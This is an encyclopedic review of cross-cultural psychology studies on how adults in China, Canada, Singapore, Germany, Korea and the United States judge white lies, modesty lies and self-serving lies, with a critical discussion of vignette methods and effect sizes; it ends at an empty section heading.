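# Cross-Cultural Studies of When Adults Judge Lying Acceptable

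## What counts as a lie and how acceptability is measured

Cross-cultural research on lying compares how people in different countries judge false statements. Psychologists and communication researchers present adults in countries such as Canada, China and Germany with the same situations, in which, for example, a guest praises a bad meal, a donor denies having given money, or a trader misleads a customer from outside the community. Participants say how good or bad the statement was, or whether they would have made it themselves. Much of this work starts from the expectation that people in societies that put the group ahead of the individual will be more tolerant of lies that keep relations smooth. Whether this holds depends a good deal on which lies researchers ask about and how they phrase the question.

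### The definition of a lie

A person lies by making a statement to someone else, believing it false, and intending the other person to believe it. This is the traditional definition in philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) divides it into four conditions. First, the speaker has to make a statement, in words or in an agreed sign such as a nod, so keeping quiet about a friend's bad haircut is not a lie. Second, the speaker has to believe the statement false, whether or not it is. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies when he invents a hiding place for his comrade, even though the comrade happens to be there. Third, the speaker has to address the statement to someone, so a speaker who misleads an eavesdropper has not lied to the eavesdropper. Fourth, the speaker has to want the addressee to believe the statement, which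 excludes jokes, irony and fiction.

Some deceptive remarks therefore fall outside the definition. Suppose Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that the former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it hides the fact that she went out with him the night before, so she has deceived her boyfriend without lying. Some polite falsehoods also fall outside the definition. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that the lady of the house is not at home does not lie if both of them understand the phrase to mean that she will not see anyone. White lies still count as lies, because the speaker means the listener to believe them. Some philosophers define lying more broadly, and its meaning may vary between languages.

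### Types of lie

Researchers sort lies mainly by whom the speaker means to help. A white lie, or polite lie, is meant to spare the listener's feelings, as when someone tells a friend that a new haircut looks great but doesn't think so. The blunt truth is the honest but possibly hurtful remark the speaker could have made instead.

A modesty lie denies or plays down the speaker's own good deed or achievement. For example, a student who came top in an exam might tell classmates that it went badly. In *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, Ma, Chen and Yik (2026) define it somewhat more narrowly, as understating an accomplishment relative to peers. Falsely denying that one gave money to a neighbour fits the broader definition but perhaps not theirs.

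A group-protecting lie benefits or shields a group the speaker belongs to, as when a footballer tells the referee that a team-mate never touched the ball. Some authors call these blue lies or collective lies. *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, a paper about Chinese preschoolers, applies the term to lies that benefit both the speaker and others.

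A self-serving lie benefits the speaker or hides the speaker's wrongdoing. *Everybody Else Is Doing It* gives the example of a child who claims to have finished the homework in order to watch television, and it calls all such lies "antisocial". Other researchers use the word only for lies that conceal a misdeed such as theft or an affair, so their participants are rating much more serious lies.

Real lies do not always fit one type. An employee who praises a manager's dull speech may want both to spare the manager's feelings and to get promoted. Researchers who want to isolate one motive have to write a story in which that motive is clear.

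### How a vignette study works

The main tool for this is the vignette, a short written or filmed story whose character lies or tells the truth. A typical item runs like this. Lin's aunt gives her a sweater for her birthday. Lin thinks it is ugly. The aunt asks whether she likes it, and Lin says that she loves it. The participant first says whether Lin's statement was a truth or a lie, and then rates it on a seven-point scale:

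| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −3 | very bad |
| −2 | bad |
| −1 | somewhat bad |
| 0 | not good or bad |
| +1 | somewhat good |
| +2 | good |
| +3 | very good |

Next the participant imagines that Lin instead said she does not like the sweater, and classifies and rates that statement too. Some participants see the lie first and others the truth, so that the order does not bias the averages. Researchers may drop the ratings of anyone who misclassified the statement, and they often average over two or more stories of the same type so that a result does not depend on a single story. To compare countries, they translate the story, have a second person translate it back as a check, and give the characters local names.

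Without the second rating, a study could miss differences between countries. Suppose that people in two countries give Lin's white lie the same average rating, −0.5, but rate the blunt truth −1.5 in the first country and +1 in the second. People in the first country think both options are bad but the lie is less bad, while people in the second think Lin should have told her aunt the truth.

Some studies use other formats. Ma and colleagues had participants choose between two characters presented side by side. Other studies, including *Differences in the Evaluation of Prosocial Lies* (2019), replaced the written story with videos of about ten seconds, which let viewers hear the tone of voice as well as the words.

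### Reading an effect size

When average ratings differ between countries, a significance test indicates whether chance alone would easily produce a gap that large. It does not measure how much the gap matters, and with enough participants even a trivial gap passes. For size, many of these studies report partial eta squared, written ηp². It is the share of the variation in ratings that goes with one factor, such as country, once the variation due to the other factors in the analysis, such as age group, has been set aside:

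$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. The "effect" part is the variation between the countries' averages, and the "error" part is the remaining variation among people within the same group. When a study compares separate groups of people, readers can also calculate ηp² from the published F statistic. If 303 people from three countries rate Lin's lie and the result is F(2, 300) = 10, then ηp² is (10 × 2) / (10 × 2 + 300), or about 0.06. Country therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation, and the other 94% is among people from the same country.

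The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested treating an ηp² of 0.01 as small, 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large. The word "medium" can mislead, because with two countries of equal sample size and bell-shaped ratings, 0.06 means that a person picked at random from the more approving country would give the higher rating about 64 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. At 0.14 the figure is about 72. Cohen's benchmarks also suit comparisons between separate groups better than comparisons of two ratings by the same person. Having each participant rate both the lie and the truth usually raises ηp² for the same gap in averages, so a value for lie against truth can't be compared directly with a value for China against Canada.

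### Four questions about one statement

"Is this lie acceptable?" can mean at least four things: whether the statement is a lie, whether it is morally good or bad, whether it is socially appropriate, and whether the respondent would say it. Researchers often ask about one of these and discuss the answer as if it also applied to the others.

In a story that linguists put to people in Ecuador, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good on her. He says yes, though he finds it ugly and too tight. One respondent might consistently say that Jacobo lied, that the lie was somewhat bad (−1) because Teresa trusts his eye and will now wear the dress to work, that it was appropriate because anyone would expect a husband to say it, and that she would have said it too, to avoid a quarrel. Her brother might think the lie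 kind and rate it +1, but say he would never try it because his face would give him away. He is more tolerant than his sister if tolerance is measured by moral ratings, but less tolerant if it is measured by predicted behaviour.

In the 2019 video study, 20 Canadian, 20 Chinese and 20 German adults rated how polite and how socially appropriate each reply was, then answered yes or no to "Would you respond in a similar way?" All three groups found white lies more polite than blunt truths, but the German participants judged the blunt truths more appropriate and more often said they would use them. This difference would not have appeared if participants had rated only politeness.

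Participants do not always identify the untrue statement. In one experiment, Ma and colleagues described two people who had each got two out of four answers right on a test. One reported this score accurately, and the other claimed to have got all four right. When asked which of them had not told the truth, 12% of the 49 Chinese college students in the analysis failed to pick the one who had inflated the score, although all of them had passed a memory check on what each character said. Some of these errors may have been due to carelessness. The students also answered separate questions about which character was more modest, which deserved more praise and which other people would like more, so the researchers could separate moral judgments from guesses about popularity.

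Another approach measures a person's general attitude to lying rather than their judgment of particular situations. Oliveira and Levine (2008), in *Lie Acceptability*, revised an older questionnaire into the Lie Acceptability Scale and tested it on 312 people. Similar items appear in Macmillan's *Test Your Deception Acceptance*, a self-quiz adapted from the 1992 version, which includes "It is okay to lie to achieve your goals" and "It is often better to lie than to hurt someone's feelings". Answers in the 2008 study fitted a model with a single underlying attitude acceptably well. People with higher scores tended to be more narcissistic and less religious, and they rated themselves more likely to use outright lies, misleading omissions and equivocal messages. The study did not find the expected difference between men and women.

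The scale is useful for comparing individuals but less suited to comparing cultures. It covers deceptive communication in general, including omissions that are not lies under the traditional definition. It also gives a single total, so a person who strongly approves of white lies and rejects self-serving ones can get the same score as someone who is lukewarm about both. Most theories of cultural difference are about this contrast between attitudes to white lies and attitudes to self-serving ones.

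### Individualism, collectivism and self-construal

Those theories rely heavily on the terms "individualist" and "collectivist", which were first used in this context to describe countries. In the 1970s the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires from employees of IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. In *National Cultures, Organizational Cultures, and the Role of Management*, Hofstede (2011) recalls that he spent a long time comparing individuals without success, and could make sense of the data only when he compared countries' average answers. One dimension he found runs from collectivism to individualism, scored from roughly 0 to 100. People in an individualist society expect one another to make their own choices, while in a collectivist society a person's place in a larger whole, such as the family, largely determines what others expect of them. Hofstede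 warns in *The 6D model of national culture* that there is also a good deal of variation within countries. Individualism scores rise with national wealth, so comparing an individualist country with a collectivist one tends to mean comparing a richer country with a poorer one.

Psychologists also use "individualism" and "collectivism" for scores given to individual people. Participants report, for example, how often they consult their family before a big decision or how far they see themselves as their own person, and the researcher averages the answers into a collectivism score and an individualism score. The two scores use different items, so one person can be high on both. Hofstede insists that the dimensions for comparing societies differ from those for comparing individuals, so a personal score can't be read as a smaller version of a country score. A Canadian participant may well be more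 collectivist than a Chinese participant in the same study, and researchers who record only nationality can't detect this.

A related idea is self-construal, or how people understand who they are. Markus and Kitayama (1991), in *Culture and the Self*, distinguished two kinds. People with an independent construal make sense of their behaviour through their own thoughts and feelings, while people with an interdependent construal see themselves as part of a relationship and guide their behaviour by what they believe the others in it think and feel. Describing oneself as creative reflects the independent view, and describing oneself as very polite in front of one's professor reflects the interdependent view. They associated the independent view with much of American and Western European culture, and the interdependent view with Japanese and other Asian cultures, African and Latin American cultures,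 and many southern European ones, but stressed that individuals within each culture differ. The evidence for these regional differences is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. According to *Beyond the ‘east–west’ dichotomy* (2016), the usual self-report measures often fail to show them.

The theory gives a reason why lying might look different from the two standpoints. Markus and Kitayama argued that private opinions are secondary for an interdependent self, and that controlling them is a sign of maturity. On that view, Lin's dislike of the sweater is not a very important fact about her, and hiding it from her aunt is what a mature adult does. If her tastes are instead central to who she is, the same white lie misrepresents something important about her.

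### The standard prediction

Most of the studies test whether, as these ideas imply, people in collectivist societies accept more lies that preserve harmony. One common argument is based on "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the public self-image that a person wants others to accept. If people in collectivist cultures care more about face, they should be more willing to lie to protect it. A white lie saves the listener's face. A modesty lie keeps the speaker from standing above others. A group-protecting lie puts the in-group, the people the speaker identifies with, ahead of an out-group that has a claim to the truth.

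The harmony argument does not justify self-serving lies, which makes it easier to test. If Chinese participants rated white lies as more acceptable than Canadians did but rated lies about theft the same, harmony would be a plausible explanation. If they rated every lie as more acceptable, the cause might be something else, perhaps only a habit of avoiding the bottom of the scale.

Other cultural differences can produce the same pattern or disrupt it. The researchers in the 2019 video study expected German participants to favour blunt truths because earlier work had found German conversation direct, but they expected Canadians, who are also individualist, to be more indirect. Modesty may also be a separate norm. Ma and colleagues point out that China's official third-grade language textbook contains a parable about the consequences of boasting. An adult who accepted that lesson could approve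 of a modesty lie without being especially collectivist in other ways.

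## Experiments on denying one's own good deeds and achievements

Research on modesty lies began with children. In *Chinese and Canadian Children's Evaluations of Lying and Truth Telling*, Lee, Cameron and colleagues (1997) told 7-, 9- and 11-year-olds short stories about a child who did something good or bad and then lied or told the truth about it. In one story, reproduced on the teaching website tutor2u, bad weather keeps Alex's class indoors at recess, and Alex tidies up and then denies it. Fu and Lee (2024), two of the original researchers, report in *Psychological and behavioral stability in a rapid changing society* that Canadian children disapproved of such denials at every age, while Chinese children disapproved at 7, leaned towards approval at 9 and clearly approved at 11. Older Chinese children also thought less of a character who truthfully took the credit than younger ones did.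 Fu and Lee call this combination the modesty effect.

### Adults in China and Canada

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2001), in *Chinese and Canadian Adults’ Categorization and Evaluation of Lie- and Truth-Telling*, found two differences between the groups. The first was that Chinese adults rated denying a good deed positively and admitting it negatively. Suppose that a woman has quietly paid a neighbour's hospital bill, and the neighbour's son asks whether it was her. On these results, a typical Chinese participant would approve of "No, it wasn't me" and disapprove of "Yes, it was". The researchers attributed the difference to the greater weight that Chinese culture gives to modesty.

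The second difference was that Canadian adults classed the denial as a lie and Chinese adults did not. This makes the ratings harder to interpret, because people who don't think a statement is a lie can approve of it without approving of lying.

There are at least two ways to explain the Chinese answers. The denial may be a convention, like the servant's "not at home". If the neighbour's son knows that decent people always deny such things, the woman may not expect him to believe her, and under the traditional definition she has not lied. Alternatively, she may mean to mislead him, but Chinese speakers may use the word "lie" only for falsehoods that deserve blame. In that case she has lied by the traditional definition, and Chinese adults do approve of a lie. Asking participants whether they thought the listener would believe the denial would help show which explanation is right.

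Children's answers suggest that someone can call a false denial a lie and still approve of it. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2001), in *Taiwan and Mainland Chinese and Canadian children's categorization and evaluation*, told similar stories to children aged 7, 9 and 11 in three places. Most children in all three called the false denials lies, yet the older Chinese children still rated them positively. It is less clear whether Chinese adults would do the same if pressed on whether the denials were lies.

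There is little further evidence on adults. Fu and Lee cite one other study that they say shows the effect in adults, a 2011 comparison of adolescents and adults in China and the United States by Fu, Heyman and Lee. The evidence on actual behaviour again comes from children. *Learning to Be Unsung Heroes* (Fu, Heyman and colleagues, 2016) studied what 378 children in China and Canada said about good deeds they had really done. False denials became more common with age only among the Chinese children. The approval that Chinese children express in vignettes is therefore probably reflected in their behaviour, though a child who denies a good deed to a teacher may be shy as well as modest.

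### A choice between honesty and modesty

More recent experiments give a less clear picture of Chinese adults. Ma and colleagues also wrote a version of their test-score story in which the liar is modest instead of boastful. The two people again get two out of four answers right, but this time none of their classmates gets any right, and the liar claims to have got every answer wrong.

The 49 college students who had judged the boaster (Study 1A) then judged this pair (Study 1B). Another 49 students saw only the modest version (Study 2), for a total of 98 adults. The table gives the share of adults who chose the truth-teller.

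| Which person … | Boasting lie (Study 1A) | Modesty lie, after the boasting story (Study 1B) | Modesty lie only (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deserves more praise? | 88% | 51% | 63% |
| would other people like more? | 82% | 37% | 59% |

When the lie was a boast, a large majority favoured the truth-teller. When the lie was modest, none of the four percentages differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance. With only 49 students in each group, however, the studies could have missed a real preference among Chinese students. In Study 2, 31 of the 49 thought the truth-teller deserved more praise, and one more would have made the result significant at the usual threshold. Across both groups, 56 of 98 chose the truth-teller as deserving more praise and 47 of 98 as more likable.

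The order of the studies may partly explain the jump in likability from 37% to 59%. Students in Study 1B had just met a boaster, which probably made a self-effacing classmate more appealing. Ma and colleagues suggest that a similar contrast effect explains why the truth-teller seemed warmer to participants in Study 2 than to those in Study 1B. Study 2 is therefore the better guide to what students think of a modesty lie when they haven't just met a boaster, and its participants slightly favoured honesty.

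These students do not seem to share the distaste for truthful credit-taking that Fu and colleagues found in 2001, but the two studies measured different things. A forced choice shows which person a participant ranks higher, and someone who picks the truth-teller may think well of both. The lies also differed, since denying a gift of money misleads the listener about who was generous, while claiming to have failed a test misleads the listener about the speaker's ability. Ma and colleagues also point out that presenting two people side by side encourages deliberate comparison, in which honesty may be the easier standard to apply.

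The other questions did favour the truth-teller, but the researchers analysed them for adults and children aged 5 to 11 together. Participants judged who was warmer, through questions about traits such as friendliness, and who was more competent. They said which person they would rather share a secret or a snack with. They also saw unfamiliar objects to which the two people gave different invented names, such as *woxie* and *tuodie*, and chose whose name to use, which tests whom they trust as a source of information. Here are the odds that a typical participant chose the truth-teller:

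| Measure | Boasting lie (Study 1A) | Modesty lie (Study 1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 14.7 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Competence | 4.9 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| Company | 16.9 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| Source of information | 4.6 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |

Odds of 14.7 to 1 mean that participants chose the truth-teller about 94 times in 100, and odds of 1.8 to 1 mean about 65 times in 100. Modesty therefore reduced the truth-teller's advantage considerably on every measure but did not eliminate it on any. In Study 2, the odds for warmth were similar, at about 2 to 1. Children made up two thirds of the sample in Study 1B, but the researchers found no reliable difference between children and adults on these four measures in that study. When they combined Study 1B with Study 2, adults favoured the truth-teller less than children did on competence. The warmth score probably overstates the truth-teller's advantage a little,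 because one of its four traits is sincerity, and few people would call a liar the more sincere of two people.

### Recognising a lie as modest

Near the end of each session, participants said which of the two people was more modest and which had not told the truth. In Study 1B, 90% of the adults and 56% of the children named the understater as more modest. With age group and answers to the honesty question held constant, their odds of finding the truth-teller warmer were about a twentieth of those of other participants. In the combined analysis of Studies 1B and 2, their odds were about a ninth as high for finding the truth-teller warmer and about a third as high for trusting the truth-teller as a source. By contrast, participants in Study 1B who correctly said that the understater had not told the truth had 12 times everyone else's odds of finding the truth-teller warmer.

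Ma and colleagues conclude that a cultural convention can qualify people's preference for honesty without overriding it. This fits the data but needs some care as an account of adults. Only five of the 49 adults in Study 1B failed to see the understater as more modest, against about 43 of the 97 children, so the comparison is largely between children who understood modesty and children who didn't. The researchers also didn't control who saw the lie as modest. Participants who already liked the understater may have been more likely to call that person modest, rather than liking the person for seeming modest. And although nearly all the adults recognised the modesty, about half of them still thought the truth-teller deserved more praise, which suggests that people can recognise a remark as modest without thinking modesty a good enough reason for a false statement.

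The honesty question also bears on the 2001 finding that Chinese adults do not class a modest denial as a lie. In Study 1B, 82% of the adults named the understater as the person who had not told the truth, compared with 88% who had named the boaster in Study 1A. The gap amounts to three students in a group of 49, and it should have been much larger if Chinese adults did not notice that modest statements were false. However, the researchers asked who "did not tell the truth", and a participant can accept that a statement is untrue but decline to call it a lie. The 2001 finding may well reflect how Chinese adults use the word "lie" rather than a failure to notice falsehood.

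The story may have made modesty look less attractive than usual. Claiming to have got everything wrong is an extreme form of modesty, and Ma and colleagues suggest that future studies use milder forms, such as admitting a success while playing down one's part in it. The classmates had all scored zero, so the lie may also have looked like an attempt to spare their feelings, which would make it partly a white lie.

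The participants were Han Chinese students aged about 21, who may value modesty less than their elders. In a survey of 1,068 Chinese people aged 20 to 53, *Development and Validation of the Chinese Modesty Scale (CMS)* found that working people valued modesty for its own sake more than undergraduates and postgraduates did. Some of the students may also have paid little attention. Eight of the original 57 adults in Study 1A were excluded from the analysis because they failed a simple memory check three times, compared with three of 108 children, perhaps because an experimenter read the story aloud to the children.

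Ma and colleagues also had no Western comparison group, which is a more basic limit. O'Connor and colleagues did collect modesty ratings in Canada, Singapore and China in 2022. Canadian or German students would quite likely also favour a truth-teller less when the alternative is a modest liar instead of a boaster, since dislike of boasting is not confined to East Asia. In *The development of an understanding of modesty* (2000), Banerjee, a psychologist at the University of Sussex in England, found that children from the age of 8 viewed modest replies more favourably than immodest ones. The experiments by Ma and colleagues show that Chinese students weigh modesty against honesty, but not that they weigh it more heavily than students elsewhere.

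### The claim of thirty years' stability

Fu and Lee argue that the modesty effect, whose discovery they date to 1995, has hardly changed in about 30 years. They wrote for a Chinese psychology journal's special issue on social change and offered the effect as a counterexample to the other articles, which reported changes such as unusual names becoming more common and married couples becoming more satisfied. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1978 and 2017, but Fu and Lee think the modesty effect comes from Confucian and collectivist values that are too deep for economic change to alter.

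Fu and Lee's main evidence is a graph of how Chinese and Western children rated modesty lies and truthful admissions in six articles published between 1997 and 2016. It covers 19 years rather than 30, and publication dates only roughly indicate when the children took part. Cameron Child and Teen Studies' *Cross-cultural studies of veracity*, a laboratory's publication list, shows that members of the team presented results on modesty among Chinese-Canadian children in 2007, five years before the corresponding article. The six studies also differed in their samples and purposes. Fu and Lee compare them by eye and do not report a statistical test of whether the gap between Chinese and Western children narrowed. A large change would probably have shown up anyway, but differences between the studies could hide a moderate one.

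The graph includes no data on adults, so it can't show whether Chinese adults today think as Chinese adults did in 2001. The students in the 2026 experiments grew up around the time of the last studies in the graph. Their divided answers could mean that the effect has weakened, that it fades after childhood, or that the new task measures something else. To find out, researchers would have to give the 2001 stories to a comparable sample of adults now.

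Another reason for caution is that Lee is an author of all six studies, and Fu of five. Repeating a method makes results easier to compare, but any peculiarity in the stories or the scale would recur in each study. Ma and colleagues, who worked outside this group, changed the task and found a milder effect.

Taiwan became rich earlier than the mainland and did not go through the Cultural Revolution. According to Fu and Lee, its schools also left modesty out of early moral education, whereas mainland schools taught it. If school lessons were the main cause of the effect, Taiwanese children should have shown less of it, but in both places 7-year-olds rated modesty lies negatively and 11-year-olds rated them quite positively. The comparison weakens the case for the school curriculum as the main cause and shows that the effect can exist in a much richer society. It does not show that the effect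 was stable over time in either place, since the children in both were tested for a single study.

Japan, which also industrialised early, partly fits the pattern. In a 2010 study by Heyman, Itakura and Lee, Japanese children aged 7 to 11 viewed modesty lies more favourably overall than American children did. But according to *No good deed goes unpunished*, a review of research on how people react to generosity, approval of modest liars rose with age in both countries. The two groups differed more clearly in their attitudes to the truth, as only the Japanese children tended to disapprove of a character who truthfully accepted praise. Chinese adults similarly rated truthful admissions negatively in 2001. Fu and Lee say that the effect also exists in South Korea, but the four studies they cite there compared participants from mainland China, Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States.

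Japanese children thought less of a character who admitted a good deed in public than of one who admitted it in private, which suggests that they objected more to showing off than to telling the truth. Japanese adults' modest speech also depends on circumstances, and in some experiments it faded when researchers paid participants to be accurate.

Fu, Brunet and colleagues (2010), in *Chinese children's moral evaluation of lies and truths*, tested the effect of an audience in China with a story in which a teacher asks about a good deed either in front of others or in private. Rural children and children with a parent in a nonprofessional job were harsher on truthful admissions made in public. Fu and Lee's later summary instead attributes this reaction to urban children and children of professionals, so the social pattern is uncertain. In both accounts, children whose parents scored higher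 on collectivism valued modesty lies more. Because all the families were Chinese, that result supports Fu and Lee's explanation better than a comparison of countries can. However, it relates parents' values to their children's ratings, not adults' values to their own ratings.

### Chinese families in Canada

A 2012 study by Cameron, Lau, Fu and Lee compared children aged 7 to 11 in mainland China with Chinese-Canadian and white Canadian children. Mainland children judged modesty lies more favourably and boastful truths less favourably than white Canadian children did, and the gap widened with age, as *Decision Makers Use Norms, Not Cost-Benefit Analysis* notes.

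Chinese-Canadian children as a whole still showed the modesty effect, but Fu and Lee report that those born in Canada answered more like white Canadians. Among those who had immigrated, the effect was weaker the younger they had been on arrival. Fu and Lee also say that children who immigrated in adolescence or later closely resembled children in China. This cannot be right, because the sample was aged 7 to 11, but it may refer to the latest arrivals.

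So the effect can weaken a great deal within one generation when children grow up in different surroundings, even with Chinese parents. This is compatible with the effect's stability inside China, where children still learned modesty from the people around them while incomes rose. Fu and Lee suggest that childhood may be a critical period for learning to value modesty. But among children of the same age, those who arrived younger have also lived in Canada longer, which could explain the pattern just as well. A better test would compare adults who had lived in Canada for the same number of years but had moved there at different ages.

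## Experiments on polite white lies

Researchers long had to compare separate studies to learn whether Chinese adults accept white lies more readily than North American adults, and the results conflicted. In 2009 Xu and colleagues reported that Chinese children and adults preferred a polite lie to a blunt truth. A year later Xu's team found that Chinese children preferred the blunt truth, as did North American children in other studies. Because the studies used different stories and age groups, they were a poor basis for comparing cultures. In 2022 O'Connor and colleagues gave the same stories to adults in three countries.

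### The same stories in Canada, Singapore and China

Roughly half of the 401 participants in each country were university students aged about 20, and the rest were people aged 60 to 86 whom the researchers recruited at community events. Each participant read six stories in which a character of their own gender and country could either lie or tell the truth. Two stories involved white lies, about liking a gift or about how someone looked. Two involved modesty lies, about a donation or an award, and two involved self-serving lies to hide a theft or an affair. Participants rated both the lie and the matching truth on the scale from −3 to +3, and the researchers excluded the roughly 5% of statements that participants had mislabelled.

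Adults in China rated white lies most acceptable, as the harmony argument predicts. Their average rating was 0.44 points higher than the combined average for Canadians and Singaporeans, and their higher collectivism scores statistically accounted for a small part of the gap.

Singaporeans gave white lies the lowest ratings of all, although the difference from Canada was small enough to be chance (p = 0.065). The researchers had expected Singapore to fall in the middle, since it combines Confucian traditions with strong British influence. Ethnicity can't explain the gap between Singapore and China, because 84% of the Singaporean students and 94% of the older Singaporean adults were ethnic Chinese, and the gap remained when the researchers left out everyone else. They suggest that Singapore's modern, multicultural values put more weight on individual honesty, but they did not test this.

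### Age against country

Age mattered more than country for white lies. This table gives the partial eta squared (ηp²) for each:

| Statement | Age group | Country |
|---|---|---|
| White lie | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Blunt truth | 0.140 | none reported |
| Modesty lie | 0.056 | 0.074 |
| Truthful admission of a good deed or award | 0.123 | no reliable difference |
| Self-serving lie | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| Truthful admission of wrongdoing | no reliable difference | 0.112 |

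In Canada and China, students on average rated white lies positively and older adults rated them negatively. A typical Canadian student would approve of Lin telling her aunt that she loves an ugly sweater, and a typical older adult in China would not, even though the overall average rating was higher in China than in Canada. In Singapore, students also disapproved of white lies, and the two age groups did not differ reliably.

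The age difference in ratings of white lies was largest in China (ηp² = 0.267, against 0.092 in Canada). If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, a random Chinese student would rate the white lie higher than a random older Chinese adult about 80% of the time. Older adults in all three countries also rated the blunt truth more favorably than students did, again most strongly in China (ηp² = 0.295). Older adults would rather Lin told her aunt that she doesn't like the sweater. The blunt-truth analysis covers about 70 fewer people than the white-lie analysis, so the two sets of ratings do not come from exactly the same participants.

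Modesty lies produced a different pattern. Older Canadians and Singaporeans judged them more harshly than students did, but in China the two age groups agreed, even though older Chinese adults disapproved of white lies more than students did. If the same wish for harmony explained approval of both kinds of lie, we would expect older Chinese adults to approve less of both. Modesty may well be a separate norm, which older Chinese people kept while valuing frankness about gifts and clothes.

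It is less clear that age itself causes these differences. The researchers suggest that people who feel their time is limited invest more in close relationships, which depend on trust, and that older people cope better with hearing something unpleasant. But they tested everyone only once, and the older Chinese participants grew up before the economic reforms that began in 1978, so the differences could be generational. They could also reflect schooling, since all the younger participants were at university, whereas 18% of the older Chinese adults had finished only primary school. Comparing only people under 29 with people over 59 also makes age look more important than it would in the general population.

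### Leniency towards other lies

The Chinese adults also rated lies about theft and adultery less harshly than the Canadians did, although the harmony argument does not cover such lies. The effect of country was smaller for these lies (0.031) than for white lies or modesty lies, which still gives the argument some support, but the difference is smaller than the argument requires.

In the study, country had its largest effect on how participants rated a character who truthfully admitted a theft or an affair. Canadians rated the character most favorably, followed by Singaporeans and then Chinese participants. One possible reason is that admitting wrongdoing in China brings more shame on the people involved. Another is that Chinese participants avoided the ends of the scale, which would make their ratings of both good and bad acts less extreme. This would affect white lies less, because their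 average ratings were near zero in every group.

The study did not repeat the 2001 difference over truthfully admitting a good deed: the three countries gave such admissions similar ratings.

### Filmed lies and the case of Germany

Of Canada, China and Singapore, only Canada is an individualist country. *Differences in the Evaluation of Prosocial Lies*, a 2019 video study, adds a second, Germany. It had 60 participants aged 18 to 35, 20 from each of three countries. Each watched 210 short clips, 42 of which were used in this comparison. Those 42 showed seven scenes, each with two versions, one ending in a white lie and the other in a blunt truth. Each version was acted by a couple, by friends, and by a boss and an employee. The remaining clips contained sarcasm, teasing and other replies.

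The groups agreed that the white lies were more polite, but the Germans strongly preferred blunt truths on the other two questions. They rated blunt truths about one point more appropriate than white lies, a large gap on a five-point scale, and were about 40 percentage points more likely to say they would use blunt truths. Neither the Canadians nor the Chinese showed a reliable preference on either question.

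The Canadians answered more like the Chinese than like the Germans, although the standard theory groups Canada and Germany together as individualist and expects individualists to prefer blunt truths. The Chinese also did not show the preference for white lies that the researchers had predicted.

The researchers explain this by proposing that directness, on which they based their prediction for Germany, is a separate dimension of culture. A German colleague could then agree that praising a dull presentation is polite and still think it wrong to do so at work. This is plausible, but the study did not measure its participants' directness, so the explanation relies on national reputations for directness.

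A study with 20 people per group can easily miss a moderate preference. All three groups leaned towards saying they would tell the blunt truth, and among Canadians that tendency came fairly close to significance (p = 0.09). A larger sample might have placed the Canadians somewhere between the other two groups. The evidence that the Germans had a strong preference is better than the evidence that the Canadians and Chinese had none.

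The setting also makes the results harder to interpret. The actors were English-speaking Canadians, and the Chinese and German participants were living in Canada, where they had spent an average of about 15 and 7 months respectively. They were judging foreigners in a second language. The researchers acknowledge that Chinese students may have rated whether a reply was appropriate in Canada rather than at home, which could explain why the Chinese and Canadian ratings were so similar. They found no effect of time spent in Canada, but that test included only 40 people, none of whom had been there for more than two years. The German preference is harder to explain this way, because adapting to Canadian manners should have weakened it.

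### Koreans and Americans

The main comparisons of Koreans and Americans concern lies that protect a friend, which are not white lies in the sense used here. Park, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Differences and Similarities Between Koreans and Americans in Lying and Truth-Telling*, asked 460 people what they would do when a friend was in trouble. Koreans were more willing to lie for the friend and less willing to tell the truth. Yet Americans believed more strongly that many other people would lie, so the Koreans' greater willingness does not seem to come from a belief that such lies are common. Americans also believed more strongly that people approve of telling the truth. In a second study, with 207 people, Americans formed a better impression than Koreans did of someone who had told the truth.

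Choi's thesis *Factors Affecting How Individuals Explain Their Behavioral Intention to Others* (2008) asked students to imagine working in a campus computer store with a friend who is always late and whom the manager has threatened to fire. The friend texts from home asking the participant to cover for him, and then the manager asks where he is. The 91 Korean students who considered lying rated it 3.81 on average, and the 83 American students rated it 3.01, on scales from 1 to 7 such as bad to good and useless to useful. Both averages are below the neutral point of 4, so both groups disapproved of the lie on average, the Koreans less strongly. When asked how they would justify the lie to co-workers, students in both countries were most inclined to say that many people would do the same.

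Choi also found that Americans who thought better of the lie were more willing to tell it. Among Koreans, this link almost disappeared once Choi accounted for what the students believed other people did and expected of them. Moral ratings alone would therefore predict Americans' stated intentions better than Koreans'.

The manager in this story gains nothing from being deceived, whereas Lin's aunt keeps her pleasure in the gift. Someone could be willing to cover for a friend and still think it wrong to flatter one, so these results do not show how Koreans and Americans compare in their judgments of white lies.

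### Dodging the question

People who want to spare someone's feelings often avoid both lying and telling the blunt truth. The National Communication Association's *Culture and Deception* (2008) summarises research from the University of Hawai'i with participants in Hong Kong, Hawai'i and the mainland United States. In one scenario, someone has to comment on a co-worker's awful clothes and replies "When is lunch?" This is not a lie under the traditional definition, because a question states nothing. People with a strongly independent view of themselves rated the reply as highly deceptive, while those with a strongly interdependent view rated it as not deceptive at all.

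Kim (2008) had Koreans and Americans rate messages that relied on *nunch'i*, a Korean form of indirect communication in which the listener works out what the speaker has left unsaid. Despite their reputation for indirect speech, Koreans rated some of these messages, including ones that gave too little information, as more deceptive than Americans did. Perhaps people who are used to listening for hints are also quicker to notice when someone is hiding something.

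The vignette studies usually offer only two replies, a lie and a blunt truth, which leaves out evasion. A person who would thank the aunt warmly for thinking of her and say no more has to rate two replies she would never use. If such people are more common in one country than in another, the ratings won't show that difference in how people handle the situation.

### Evidence from other regions

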